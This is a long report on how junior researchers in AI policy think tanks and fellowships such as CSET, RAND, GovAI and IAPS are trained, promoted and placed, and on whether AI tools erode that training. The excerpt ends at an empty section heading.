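A language model can now do in minutes much of what Fedasiuk's team did by hand. It can translate contract titles, sort 523 contracts according to a written rule, write the code to count them and draft a summary of the results. It can also write a decent literature review. If juniors learned to judge evidence by doing these tasks themselves, using a model could eliminate that training as well as the tedious work.

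Employers still list these tasks in their adverts. In its July 2026 advert, CSET expected all analysts to review literature and build datasets. Another CSET position, open in 2026, involves using public tracking data to sort more than 14,000 pieces of space debris by type and by who launched them. RAND prefers qualitative research assistants with experience using AI tools, and CNAS has a similar preference.

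Job adverts are weak evidence of how much of the work juniors still do themselves. Employers reuse old wording, and "conduct literature reviews" may now mean checking reviews that a model wrote. The adverts show only that think tanks still want a junior person to be responsible for the result, and that some want that person to use AI. To find out whether juniors learn less when they use AI, researchers would have to compare what juniors can do unaided after a year of working with it and after a year without it.

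People in these jobs were also using AI before the current worry about it. Gladman, in a post that began in 2020, worked with CSET's data scientists on using language models to extract information from research papers. *Harnessed Lightning* used Elicit, but the tool's labels differed from the authors' so often that they had to keep making the decisions themselves. A current model's labels would probably match theirs much more often, which makes it more tempting to accept the model's labels without reading the contracts.

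How much of the work disappears depends partly on how hard it is to check. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a similar task in government, where licensing officers decide which export control category a product belongs to. According to the brief, checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so human review of a model's answers saves no labour. Something similar probably applies to deciding whether a Chinese contract is really about AI. A team that wants every label checked would still need somebody to read all 523 contracts. That person would get much of the old training but might learn less from it, since it is easy to accept a plausible answer without much thought.

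Many teams will check only a sample of the contracts. Juniors may not lose much training as a result, because an analyst probably learns most of what there is to learn about misleading search terms from the first 50 or 100, and reading the remaining 400 is mostly repetition. If AI tools remove only that repetition, an analyst who finishes the data work in two weeks instead of four months could try a second question, perhaps one of their own, and so practise the skill these jobs train worst.

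A more serious worry is that the senior researcher may stop needing the junior's drafts. The anonymous assistant got good corrections because his employer depended on his literature reviews. An employer who can get a passable review from a model within an hour has less reason to spend an afternoon explaining what is wrong with a beginner's version. Juniors would then depend more for corrections on goodwill, or on managers who treat training as part of the job. This prediction is based on incentives, and it could be wrong if senior researchers find they can't trust a model's review without a junior who has read the papers.

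When people use the tools probably matters too. Fedasiuk and colleagues labelled the contracts before running Elicit. A team that did the same for even its first 50 contracts would give its junior member practice on the hard cases and have labels to check the model against.

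## Three-month fellowships built around one research project

A GovAI seasonal fellow doing research has two weeks to choose a question and ten weeks to answer it, whereas assistants and analysts usually work on questions that a senior colleague has chosen. GovAI runs the fellowship every winter and summer, with 40 to 50 people in London and a smaller group in Washington.

### From a question to a finished project

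Fellows get help finding a topic. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a 2026 job advert, describes staff collecting project suggestions from GovAI's researchers and outside contacts and pairing each fellow with a supervisor. Fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field and discussing possible projects, then settle on a proposal. They also decide whether to write a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. The format matters because an op-ed can come out while officials are still debating a rule, whereas a journal article may take a year.

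Much of the skill is in narrowing the question. A fellow might arrive wanting to know whether US export controls are slowing Chinese AI, which nobody could settle in ten weeks. But the fellow may be able to estimate how many chips a proposed rule would cover, which an official drafting the rule would want to know. A supervisor who knows the field can point out which smaller questions someone has already answered.

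GovAI looks for this skill when it selects fellows. It wants people who can prioritise between research directions and judge which are feasible, or who show signs of being able to learn to do so. So some fellows are probably already good at choosing questions when they arrive.

During the next ten weeks, the supervisor is mainly responsible for commenting on the work. A research manager meets each fellow weekly, makes sure they set goals and deadlines, and helps them look for their next job. In London, each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows. Separating the two roles makes sense, since an expert on chip policy may be slow to notice that a fellow is three weeks behind. It also gives fellows someone to tell if their supervisor stops replying. But GovAI prefers, and does not require, that its London managers have research experience, so fellows rely mostly on their supervisor for expert correction.

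Finding enough good supervisors must be difficult. According to its annual report for 2025, GovAI has a research team of 17 people and plans to expand it by 25–50% in 2026. When it hosts groups in both cities in the same summer, it has 60 to 70 fellows at once, so either each researcher supervises about three of them or many supervisors come from outside. An outside supervisor may know more about the topic but also has to satisfy another employer. Applicants should ask who would supervise them and how many other fellows that person supervises.

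Fellows also attend weekly seminars, question-and-answer sessions with experts, and skills workshops. They present unfinished projects to other fellows, who can spot gaps in an argument but are less likely to know, for example, that a ministry rejected the same proposal last year.

### The applied track

In summer 2026, GovAI added an applied track in London for people who want to do something other than research. It did so because of a shortage of operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who work directly with policymakers. Applied fellows take on projects that GovAI or a partner organisation proposes. Partners that summer included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI lists past projects such as organising a series of events, designing a training programme for policymakers, and writing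 memos on policies still under development.

An applied fellow gets less practice choosing a question but is more likely to have someone waiting for the result. The tracks aren't strictly split between research and policy. GovAI's researchers present research to policymakers themselves, so it directs people who want to do that work to the research track.

### What became of some projects

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) notes that some fellows tried entirely new subjects while others extended earlier work. This makes finished projects hard to compare, because a good paper by someone who had already spent two years on the subject is weak evidence of what the fellowship taught them. GovAI's list of its 2025 publications also doesn't mark which began as fellows' projects.

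Hamish Low spent a GovAI summer fellowship studying Britain's AI sovereignty and its strategy for computing power. No published report from the project is easy to find, though Low may have written one for private readers. Low then appears in *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, a list from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that runs a similar programme. Calvin Duff, who had worked at the Foreign Office, used a GovAI winter fellowship to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays about transformative AI. He also went on to a fellowship at IAPS, according to its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. For both, the next step on public record was another short programme. Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go*, found that over 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards.

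As a 2023 fellow at ERA, a programme in Cambridge, Claire Dennis studied what role the United Nations could play in governing AI and co-wrote a report on it with people from the Simon Institute and UN University. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists her later year-long post at GovAI, followed by a job on AI governance at Microsoft. At IAPS, Dave Banerjee wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and hidden loyalties, and IAPS later hired him as a researcher.

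ERA and IAPS chose to feature these two people, so their careers are probably better than average. Even in these cases, an outsider can trace a report and a job but would find it much harder to connect a fellow's project to a government or company decision.

### How much of an apprenticeship fits into twelve weeks

A good answer to a fellow's research question could be useful to someone, but fellows who pick their own question may find that nobody was waiting for the answer. An assistant checking figures for a report that comes out next month has less freedom, but their work is more likely to be read.

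GovAI schedules more feedback than most think tank job adverts promise. Its fellows in Washington, for example, meet their supervisors every week. It is less clear how much effort supervisors put in, since they can usually do without the fellow's paper, whereas the anonymous assistant's employer needed his drafts.

By the third week, fellows are in charge of a whole project, which an assistant may not be after two years. They have to defend their choice of question to a supervisor and other fellows, and if it was a bad choice, they have to work on it for ten weeks anyway. This lets them practice choosing questions at low risk, because a bad one wastes only a few months of one person's time. But their responsibility stops growing there, because the fellowship ends before anyone could trust them with a second, larger project.

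Fellows need to finish something to leave with a useful record, which can include a piece of work that is clearly their own and a reference from an expert who watched them do it. If they don't finish, they still have GovAI's name on their CV.

Twelve weeks is too short to learn how an institution works. A fellow may write a sensible proposal for a new reporting rule without seeing lawyers narrow it, another department object, or the budget for enforcing it disappear. The fellow has usually left before officials respond. GovAI's one-year research scholar position, which 15 people held in 2025, partly fills this gap. GovAI has also lent some of its longer-term staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, where they could see policy work from the inside.

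### Programmes that give fellows less choice

Most IAPS fellows, by contrast, join work their supervisor already has under way, and IAPS accepts only a limited number of independent proposals, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Fellows spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks with a mentor, either there, in London or remotely. Mentors have the final say on whom they take. Joining existing work probably gives fellows closer correction but less practice at devising their own projects.

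Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, had candidates apply directly to mentors in 2025 so that projects would have a clear scope from the start. This saves time in a programme three weeks shorter than GovAI's, but fellows largely choose their projects while applying, before they have an expert to argue with.

Both programmes let fellows stay longer. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowship by four to twelve weeks, and Pivotal offers up to six months of funding, mentorship and office space for strong projects. Some fellows may extend because they need an income while they look for work. But judging by how many extended at IAPS, three months also often seems too short to finish a project.

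A student research post at CSET, such as Darrin Gladman's, lasts about as long as GovAI's fellowship, but the student sees how an established team chooses and checks its work and doesn't have to run a project alone. The post is probably the better choice for a student who has never worked on a long research project, while the fellowship is probably better for one who has and wants to find out whether they can lead a project.

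### Sorting people or training them

Many GovAI fellows might have entered the field without the fellowship, given how GovAI selects them. On this view, a short fellowship mostly identifies promising people and gives them a respected credential, because three months is too short to improve their abilities.

Programmes have published little evidence that could settle the matter. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined what 17 AI safety talent programmes publish about their results. None had published results for a comparison group, even one made up of rejected applicants. The 17 included ERA and the Horizon fellowship but not GovAI, IAPS or Pivotal. GovAI's public evidence also lacks a comparison group and relies on fellows' own opinions of how much the programme helped. MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, warns that such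 an opinion is the former fellow's "subjective view, not a controlled estimate".

Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She reads this as a sign that they were motivated enough to enter the field without help. She may be right, but people would also take part unpaid in training they expected to be very good, so the figure is weak evidence either way.

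Her proposed study, a regression discontinuity design, is more convincing. A programme would compare the people it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, and check how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in their careers would suggest that the programme had an effect. The study wouldn't show whether the effect came from better skills or from a better CV. Programmes would also need a proper basis for using applicants' data this way.

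GovAI is better placed than most to try this. It has many applicants and a database of its alumni's careers, to which it could add rejected finalists. One year's data would still give only a rough answer. If about half of each group ended up in the field, comparing 100 fellows with 100 rejected finalists would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Three years' data would reduce that to about eight. Some rejected finalists would have gone to IAPS or Pivotal, so the study would partly compare GovAI with its closest rivals, and a small difference wouldn't mean that fellowships are useless.

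Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He argued that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option. However, strong applicants might choose a fellowship for its reputation even if they expected to learn little. Bringing someone into useful work a year early is a real benefit, even if they would have got there alone. But to show that it has this effect, a programme needs evidence of when its fellows would otherwise have found jobs, and counting those now employed doesn't provide that.

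A better defence of short fellowships is that they test fit cheaply, which is useful even if nobody learns much. It is hard to tell in advance who will be good at research. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who compared their first impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers with their later views. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. Of the two people who turned out strongest, one had first seemed only "somewhat above average" and the other "below average". These are one person's retrospective judgements, but they fit the general difficulty of hiring from a CV and a writing sample. After twelve weeks, a supervisor has seen how someone handles criticism and how they respond when the data they need turn out not to exist.

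The test is also fairly cheap for whoever funds it. A London fellow's salary costs £12,000. A research manager who earns £83,000 to £105,000 and supports 20 to 30 fellows a year adds roughly £3,000 to £5,000 per fellow. Travel, office space and the supervisor's time are extra, but the total is probably still well below the cost of hiring the wrong person for two years. The test is more expensive for a fellow who gave up a permanent job to take part.

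A good result on the fellowship's research track is evidence that someone can work on their own question with expert help, but much weaker evidence that they would enjoy a job full of short deadlines, other people's drafts and roundtables. A bad result could come from a poor question or an absent supervisor, so neither the fellow nor a future employer should treat it as conclusive.

If a fellowship works as a test of fit, some fellows should find out that they don't want this kind of career. A lawyer who spends three months on AI policy, dislikes it and goes back to practising law has learned something valuable in a short time, but counts as a failure in the programme's placement rate. Funders who judge fellowships mainly by that rate give programmes a reason to admit people who are already sure of their plans, even though they benefit least from a test of fit.

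## Why most junior researchers leave within three years

A GovAI fellowship ends on a set date. CSET and CNAS advertise their junior research jobs without an end date, but people who know Washington think tanks report that juniors usually leave after two or three years. Syracuse University's *Think Tanks Field Guide*, a careers page for students, gives the same figure. 80,000 Hours' *Think tank research* says "a few years" and adds that it can be hard to rise far in a think tank without leaving at some point.

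These are practitioners' impressions, and nobody seems to have checked them with a count. 80,000 Hours drew partly on interviews with three think tank employees, and Syracuse doesn't explain where its figure comes from. A proper count would need start and leaving dates for every junior at several think tanks, including those who left policy. Some people stay much longer. *Career Advice for Policy Researchers* (Shaikh, 2025), for example, draws on eight years' experience as a think tank researcher. Two to three years is plausible as a typical stay at think tanks in general, but specialist AI groups could differ.

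### The missing middle rung

In theory, a research career at a think tank has three stages. Assistants compile data and review literature for an established researcher. Later they lead projects and supervise assistants, and eventually they direct a programme, managing other researchers and deciding what they study. Few people reach all three stages at one institution. The hardest move is from assistant to project leader, because think tanks have few research posts between assistant and senior fellow in which people lead their own projects.

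The shortage of mid-level jobs comes mainly from how think tanks raise money. Suppose a programme has a two-year grant to study export controls. The funder probably gave it because of the senior fellow's reputation, and an assistant is a cheap addition. After two years the assistant may be good enough to lead a project, but would cost more and can't yet raise the money to cover a higher salary. RAND pays its AI policy residents, who are roughly mid-level, at least $110,900 a year, over $30,000 more than a new CSET analyst can expect. A programme director who doesn't know whether the next grant will arrive takes less risk by hiring another assistant.

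Many think tanks have fewer than 20 staff, according to 80,000 Hours, so a suitable vacancy may not come up for years. Some large think tanks are collections of small programmes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, for example, has had three separate teams working on China, which sometimes compete for funding. An assistant on one team can't count on filling a vacancy on another, because that team's director may want to promote their own assistant.

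Accounts differ on what senior posts require. People who have worked in Washington policy say that leadership roles almost always go to those with substantial government or policy experience. MIT's *Think Tanks (Research Institutes & Policy Institutes)* lists a PhD or academic experience, and Syracuse lists a PhD or deep expertise. Both accounts can be right, since a think tank that resembles a university will value doctorates more than one whose directors need Pentagon contacts. Assistants won't meet either requirement by staying in their jobs, so leaving may be the quickest route to a senior think tank job.

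Tufts University's *Introduction to Working in Policy and Research* is more optimistic. It calls working as a special assistant for a few years a very common way into full-time research, though this depends on the organisation's culture.

A shortage of mid-level jobs can't fully explain why junior researchers leave. Junior communications and operations staff usually have a clearer path to promotion, yet they also often leave after two or three years for graduate school or a job elsewhere. Many junior researchers would probably do the same even if their employers created more mid-level research jobs.

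### Promotion at CSET

CSET has more room for promotion than you would expect from this account. In July 2026 it had nine senior analysts, more than twice its number of analysts, and above them were seven research fellows and three senior fellows. If nearly every analyst left within three years, CSET would have to recruit most of its senior analysts from outside. It may have recruited some of them that way. It may also have had unusually few analysts that month, since it was advertising for several more.

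At least two of the nine were promoted internally. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Jacob Feldgoise as a data research analyst, and a year later he was a senior data research analyst. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Mina Narayanan as a research analyst, and by July 2026 she was a senior research analyst. Catherine Aiken, on the data team, joined as a survey specialist and now directs data science and research.

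The same documents don't show any analyst becoming a research fellow on the full-time staff. They list titles for only some people, so a promotion could easily be missing, but CSET may promote few analysts to that level. Jack Corrigan, a senior research analyst in 2024, appears on the 2026 list as a non-resident fellow. Think tanks typically give that title to outside experts and pay them little or nothing.

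CSET's staffing figures give a rough idea of how long people stay. By early 2022, about three years after it opened, CSET had employed 95 staff, not counting students, and had 53 working full-time. Up to 42 had therefore left, depending on how many were still there part-time. That is high turnover for three years, and it fits the practitioners' account.

The figures for 2023 suggest that staff stay longer. CSET (2023) reports 63 full-time staff and 41 "new colleagues", but only ten of the newcomers were full-time employees, and the rest were mostly student assistants. If an organisation of 63 stays the same size and hires ten people a year, its staff stay for a little over six years on average. This average covers everyone from software engineers to the director, and analysts may well leave sooner. It is also based on only one year of data. Still, it makes it unlikely that nearly everybody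 leaves the centre within three years.

The way CSET funds research probably helps. It already had several years of funding, and its leadership, rather than the heads of separate programmes, approved research proposals. CSET could therefore promote an analyst without first winning a grant for that person's next project.

### Temporary jobs further up

At RAND, some juniors leave because their contracts end. RAND's July 2025 advert for an *AI Evaluations Research Associate* offered a renewable one-year term, the same as its technical associate jobs, with the possibility of longer employment after three years. RAND attributed the short term to a wish "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change", not to short grants. Associates on this term have to start thinking about their next job within months of arriving.

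RAND has mid-level jobs in AI, such as its AI policy resident posts, but these are temporary too. It even advertised a fixed-term job for a research lead on AI and cyberattacks, who would manage a team and large budgets. CNAS appoints fellows and senior fellows in its technology programme for three years.

Promotion at these employers brings more responsibility and pay, but not necessarily a permanent job. An assistant's supervisor may also be on a fixed term and could leave first. The assistant would then lose the person who knows their work best, perhaps just before needing a reference.

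### Money and staff numbers

CSET's staff grew while its founding money lasted. The grants it had secured by 2021 were meant to last through 2025. Full-time staff rose from 53 in early 2022 to 63 in 2023. By July 2026, the staff list had 49 people, over a fifth fewer than in 2023.

Unstable funding may be one reason. For 2024, CSET listed Open Philanthropy as its only donor of $10 million or more. The 2025 list doesn't include Open Philanthropy under either its old or its new name, and only two donors gave $1 million or more. CSET may have lost its main funder, or the funder may have paid for several years at once. CSET said in 2023 that it planned to diversify its funding, so it evidently saw the risk of relying on one donor. But it was still open to junior researchers in summer 2026, when it was looking for new analysts.

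RAND cut staff more abruptly. Casuso (2025), in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*, reported 192 layoffs worldwide that October. The 73 people laid off at the Santa Monica headquarters included seven policy analysts and five policy researchers. According to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, RAND laid off more than 11% of its staff, which implies that it employed about 1,700 people before the cut. A RAND spokesman described the layoffs as "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago".

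RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year that ended three weeks earlier show that spending rose by 17%, to $544 million, while income from contracts and grants stayed flat at $426 million. Federal agencies supplied 92% of the US part of that income. Donations nearly tripled, from $33 million to $97 million, but about three-quarters came with restrictions on when or how RAND could spend them. RAND couldn't necessarily use a gift for AI research to keep an analyst who worked on health care.

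Researchers at CAST, RAND's AI centre, were probably safer from the layoffs than many of their colleagues, because donors fund much of CAST's work. CAST was advertising for AI policy residents by April 2026. Some of its staff may still have lost their jobs, since the accounts don't show how much of the donated money was for AI and neither news report lists the layoffs by research centre.

Depending on one client can be worse than depending on one donor. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded think tank, lost all its work for that office. The institute's president told staff in a letter obtained by CBS News that "we cannot sustain our current staffing levels". Even an excellent assistant there could have been at risk of losing their job.

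GovAI's expansion plan for 2026 would add between four and eight researchers. Such growth helps junior researchers because it creates mid-level jobs without anyone having to leave, although GovAI could fill those jobs from outside. CNAS was hiring research assistants in 2026, but this is weak evidence of growth because it may only be replacing people who left.

### How a sponsor places a junior researcher

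Most junior researchers will have to find their next job elsewhere, so it matters a good deal who will recommend them. Besides a mentor who gives advice, it helps to have a sponsor who puts their name forward, often before a job is publicly advertised. People in Washington regularly ask one another for recommendations, and a senior fellow who has corrected someone's drafts for two years can describe that person's work in detail. Acquaintances from conferences and roundtables are less likely to give such a recommendation, but they can be very helpful with specific questions, such as what a particular office is like to work in.

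A sponsor who enters government may try to bring a junior colleague along. This is easiest when the job is a political appointment, which an administration can give to someone it knows. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* estimates that about 10% of the roughly 2,000 White House staff are political appointees, and that the government generally hires the rest through public openings. So even a well-placed sponsor can often only encourage a colleague to apply and recommend them. Most people who join the White House also have years of experience in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, which puts a typical research assistant at a disadvantage.

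Past administrations drew many people from think tanks. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of assistant secretaries at the State Department came from them. At least 66 current and former Heritage Foundation employees had joined the first Trump administration by January 2018. The Biden administration appointed more than 100 former think tank staff to influential posts.

These numbers can't show a trend, because one is a share of a single rank in one department and another concerns only one think tank. They also mostly describe senior people. An assistant secretary runs a large part of a department, and nobody gets that job after two years as a junior researcher. The figures do show that many potential sponsors entered government, but how many took a junior colleague with them is unknown.

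Such moves are hard to trace. At CSET, for example, founding director Jason Matheny took a White House post in February 2021. By early 2022 Saif Khan, a CSET researcher and former technology lawyer, was on loan to the National Security Council. Matheny may have recommended Khan, but Khan was also an expert on semiconductor supply chains who had testified to the Senate, and could easily have been chosen without a sponsor.

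No comparable count seems to exist for the second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025. Individual cases include Dean Ball, who went from the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, to advising the White House on AI that year. Ball was already a published researcher, so his case is better evidence about senior staff than about assistants.

A sponsor's usefulness in government also depends on which party holds power. 80,000 Hours warns that a think tank's partisan reputation can therefore help or hurt its staff. Presidential terms start every four years, so a junior who stays for two years has about an even chance of being there when one begins, and it may be the same president's second term. It would be unwise to take a job mainly in the hope that the boss will be appointed to a government post.

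Sponsors can be just as useful to people who want jobs outside government. The main danger is depending on only one, who may leave, fall out of favour or be slow to reply. An assistant who has done good work for two or three senior colleagues is in a much stronger position, though at a small think tank this may mean volunteering for a project outside their own programme.

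## Where former junior researchers go

None of the four employers seems to publish a full list of where its junior researchers went. Their adverts and annual reports mostly list impressive destinations, along with a few percentages that need explaining. The only count that covers a think tank's own staff, rather than people on short fellowships, is almost five years old.

### CSET's count of people in public service

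CSET calls itself a "launchpad for future decision-makers" on a page for job seekers. In early 2022, it reported that 19 former staff and students had moved into public service. That was 11% of the 95 staff and 78 students it had ever employed, but some of those people were still there. Excluding the 53 current full-time staff leaves at most 120 people who had left, and the 19 were about 16% of them. The share was presumably a little higher, because some students and part-time staff would not have left yet either.

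CSET doesn't say how many of the 19 were students, and the result depends heavily on that number. If all 19 had been staff, at least 45% of departing staff would have gone into public service, an impressive record for a three-year-old organisation. If most were students, the share was much lower.

CSET doesn't separate senior people from junior ones either. The same document lists Jason Matheny's White House appointment among the centre's milestones, so he is probably one of the 19. Saif Khan, who was on loan to the National Security Council, may be another. The count may also include people who were returning to government. Cindy Martinez, one of the student analysts, left CSET for a policy job at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. But CSET didn't get her into government, because she had already advised senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security. She went to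 CSET because government work had left her little time to keep up with new technology, which is a good use of a think tank job.

Three years is also a short time to judge careers, especially those of new graduates. But a new administration took office in January 2021, so there were more openings than usual. The share could have risen or fallen since then.

CSET doesn't seem to have published a newer count. Its summary of 2023 in numbers counts more than 300 briefings and more than 300 media interviews and quotes, but not the jobs people took next. The closest thing to a current figure is in CSET's *Empowering Tomorrow’s Leaders*, which lists researchers on temporary placements in government and named one person in July 2026.

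CSET also keeps biographies of former staff online, so an outsider could try to count where they went. Unfortunately, many of the biographies stop at CSET. CSET's *Micah Musser* and CSET's *Ashton Garriott*, both about former analysts, name no later job, and neither does CSET's *Alexandra Vreeman*, about a former communications specialist. Adding the people CSET profiled in 2022 gives six former junior researchers:

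| Person | Job at CSET | Earlier work | First known job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina Huang | Research analyst | Not stated | Fellow in a congressman's office |
| Schuyler Moore | Research analyst | Defence consultancy | Defense Innovation Board |
| Cindy Martinez | Semester research analyst | Department of Homeland Security | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Darrin Gladman | Semester research analyst | Not stated | Data scientist at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy |
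| Micah Musser | Research analyst | Research assistant at another Georgetown centre | Not stated |
| Ashton Garriott | Semester research analyst | Cybersecurity engineer advising government | Not stated |

Three of the six went first to government or Congress after leaving. This share can't be used to estimate how often junior researchers do so, because CSET picked Huang, Martinez and Gladman to show the centre at its best. The jobs they held before arriving are more informative. Moore, Martinez and Garriott had worked on defence or security, either inside government or close to it. Those three and Huang also took Georgetown's master's degree in security studies, which people usually choose because they already want this kind of career.

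### Two careers

Tina Huang's career is close to what CSET says it hopes for. She joined CSET in 2019, while studying for her master's, and wrote about how US immigration policy affects the supply of AI researchers. CSET then placed her, through a congressional fellowship, in the office of Jerry McNerney, a California congressman who co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus. In mid-2021 she went to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence to manage its policy programme. According to *Tina Huang*, a biography from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, she later worked at EqualAI, a nonprofit concerned with bias in AI, and then at Google, where she is a senior manager for internal policy on responsible AI.

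CSET helped Huang most clearly with the first step, because it arranged her placement in Congress. She credits the centre with giving her knowledge, contacts and a part in making policy, though in a profile that CSET published. Her later jobs are harder to attribute to CSET. Stanford, EqualAI and CNAS, where she held a fellowship for young national security professionals in 2022, may all have helped her get her job at Google. She may not have been one of the 19, since by early 2022 she had left Congress for a private university.

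Schuyler Moore rose much faster inside government. CSET's page *Schuyler Moore*, which it evidently hasn't updated for years, lists her as a former research analyst who is "now" at the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts who advise the US defense secretary. Moore went on to direct the board's work on science and technology and to advise on defence in the House of Representatives. In October 2022 she became the first chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US military operations in the Middle East. She held that post for over two years, until the Navy mobilised her as a reservist, according to CENTCOM's announcement of her successor.

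The dates make it hard to credit CSET with much of this. According to *Schuyler Moore* (2023), a career history that the National Defense Industrial Association published for a conference, Moore started at the Defense Innovation Board in February 2019, the month after CSET opened. She either spent a few weeks at CSET before joining the board or held both jobs at the same time.

The career history omits CSET but includes three years at a defence consultancy, where Moore managed a model that forecast the Pentagon's budget from more than 2,000 programmes. CENTCOM's announcement of her appointment, *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022), mentions her work in industry, on the board and in the House, but not at CSET. These omissions don't prove that she learned nothing there, since a short job is an obvious thing to cut from a CV. But she could already forecast the defence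 budget, which made her a strong candidate for a Pentagon advisory board with or without CSET.

### How many fellows stay in the field

GovAI has better figures than CSET, though only for its fellowships. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI says that about 60% of alumni were in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety work outside governance. These figures are more useful than a list of employers because they cover a fixed point in time and include people who went elsewhere.

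GovAI doesn't say how many people the figure covers, define "longer-term", or explain how it handled alumni it couldn't trace. The figure also comes from when the programme was smaller. It can't include anyone who came in 2025, because a year has to pass before fellows are counted. GovAI had 36 fellows in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, and planned for around 100 in 2026. If the number of suitable jobs hasn't grown as quickly, the share of fellows who find one will fall.

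GovAI reports that some of its research scholars, whose posts are closer to an ordinary think tank job, moved to the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft in 2025. It does not report how many went to each.

The only broad outside source is Clay's dataset, which also supplied the earlier figure on people who go from one fellowship to another. It covers the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay warns that both results are rough, because they came from a quick analysis that used AI tools and a personal judgement of which jobs count as AI safety.

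The people missing from the dataset are a bigger problem. Clay estimates that it covers between a third and a half of all alumni, because it includes only those who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it, so 80% is probably too high. If none of the missing people worked in AI safety, the true share would be between 27% and 40%, but that is surely too low, because some people who stay in the field also drop old fellowships from their profiles. If the dataset covers half of all alumni, and the missing half are half as likely to have stayed, the share would be 60%.

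Of the people in the dataset, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. The share among GovAI alumni was similar, at 20.3%. Fifteen of them had done another fellowship before GovAI and 12 did one afterwards. Most of the direct moves to or from GovAI involved ERA (13), IAPS (nine) and the Talos Network (seven), another AI governance programme. But only four of the 12 IAPS alumni in the dataset had done any other fellowship, which doesn't match the nine moves, so either the list of IAPS alumni is incomplete or Clay counted some moves twice.

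A second fellowship may be a reasonable step, though Clay thinks it inefficient that so many people do one. Students often do several internships before they settle on a career, and someone leaving another profession may need six months of training instead of three. But some people probably take a second fellowship because they can't find a job. A placement rate that counts the second fellowship as work in AI safety would not separate them from people who found jobs, which is a good reason to prefer GovAI's narrower measure.

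### What employers claim

Neither of these sources covers people who spent two years as research assistants at RAND or CNAS. For RAND, there is little evidence beyond what it tells applicants. In a 2025 job advert, *AI Policy Research Associate*, RAND claims that alumni of its AI centre went on to "important roles" at places such as the National Security Council, Congress, the Commerce and Defense departments, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It gives no numbers, dates or ranks. The claim would be true if only one person had gone to each place, and the one at the National Security Council could have been a research assistant or a researcher with 20 years' experience.

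GovAI uses still looser wording for applicants to its Washington fellowship, listing government bodies, think tanks and companies where its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have worked. A Senate staffer who took a fellowship and then returned to the Senate would count, and so would a GovAI employee who left government years ago. In its advert for a research manager, GovAI makes the stronger claim that former fellows went on to influential posts at the Commerce Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of War. But even this doesn't show that the fellowship got anyone into government, because some fellows were already senior officials when they arrived.

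IAPS does better by naming its 2024 fellows and describing what they did before and after the fellowship. Rida Fayyaz had managed technical projects at companies including Tesla and Apple, and became a senior programme manager for responsible AI at Microsoft. Vinay Hiremath, a software engineer, took a job at GovAI. Readers can check claims like these and see how much each person's career changed. These accounts would be more useful if IAPS updated them after two or three years.

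### Moves to AI companies

Fayyaz is one of many former fellows who joined a technology company. GovAI names Google DeepMind as a destination for its fellows in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic in 2025. None of the employers publishes a count of these moves. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in the dataset, around 30, worked at leading AI developers outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. The 30 presumably include policy staff, the group a former think tank researcher is most likely to join, but Clay doesn't separate them from engineers who make the models more capable.

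People in the field disagree about whether these moves are successes. GovAI has reason to count them as successes, since its mission is to help decision-makers in industry as well as government. Its researchers already comment on AI companies' safety frameworks, in which companies set out which risks from their models they would consider unacceptable and how they will avoid them. A former fellow who works at a company can influence its framework before any outsider sees it, and may know about unpublished test results.

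Critics who see AI companies as the source of the danger think a fellowship may do harm by supplying those companies with talented staff. An employee's income depends on the company's success, and a policy job there may involve arguing against a bill that former colleagues helped write. Donors may also feel that they paid to relieve a shortage of expertise in government but instead trained people for companies that could easily have paid for the training themselves.

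Much depends on what the person does at the company and what they would have done otherwise. For someone with Fayyaz's background, the realistic alternative to joining a responsible AI team at Microsoft may have been a job at another technology company. In that case, the fellowship probably did not deprive the government of an employee. The case of Claire Dennis, who also ended up at Microsoft, is less clear. ERA mentions that she pursued opportunities with the United Nations and the US government after her fellowship there, so she may otherwise have gone into public service.

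GovAI's 60% figure would count a safety researcher, a lobbyist and a civil servant equally, as long as each worked on AI governance. If GovAI used its alumni database to break the figure down by employer and type of job, donors who disagree about AI companies could each decide which career moves to count as successes.

### What former fellows think they gained

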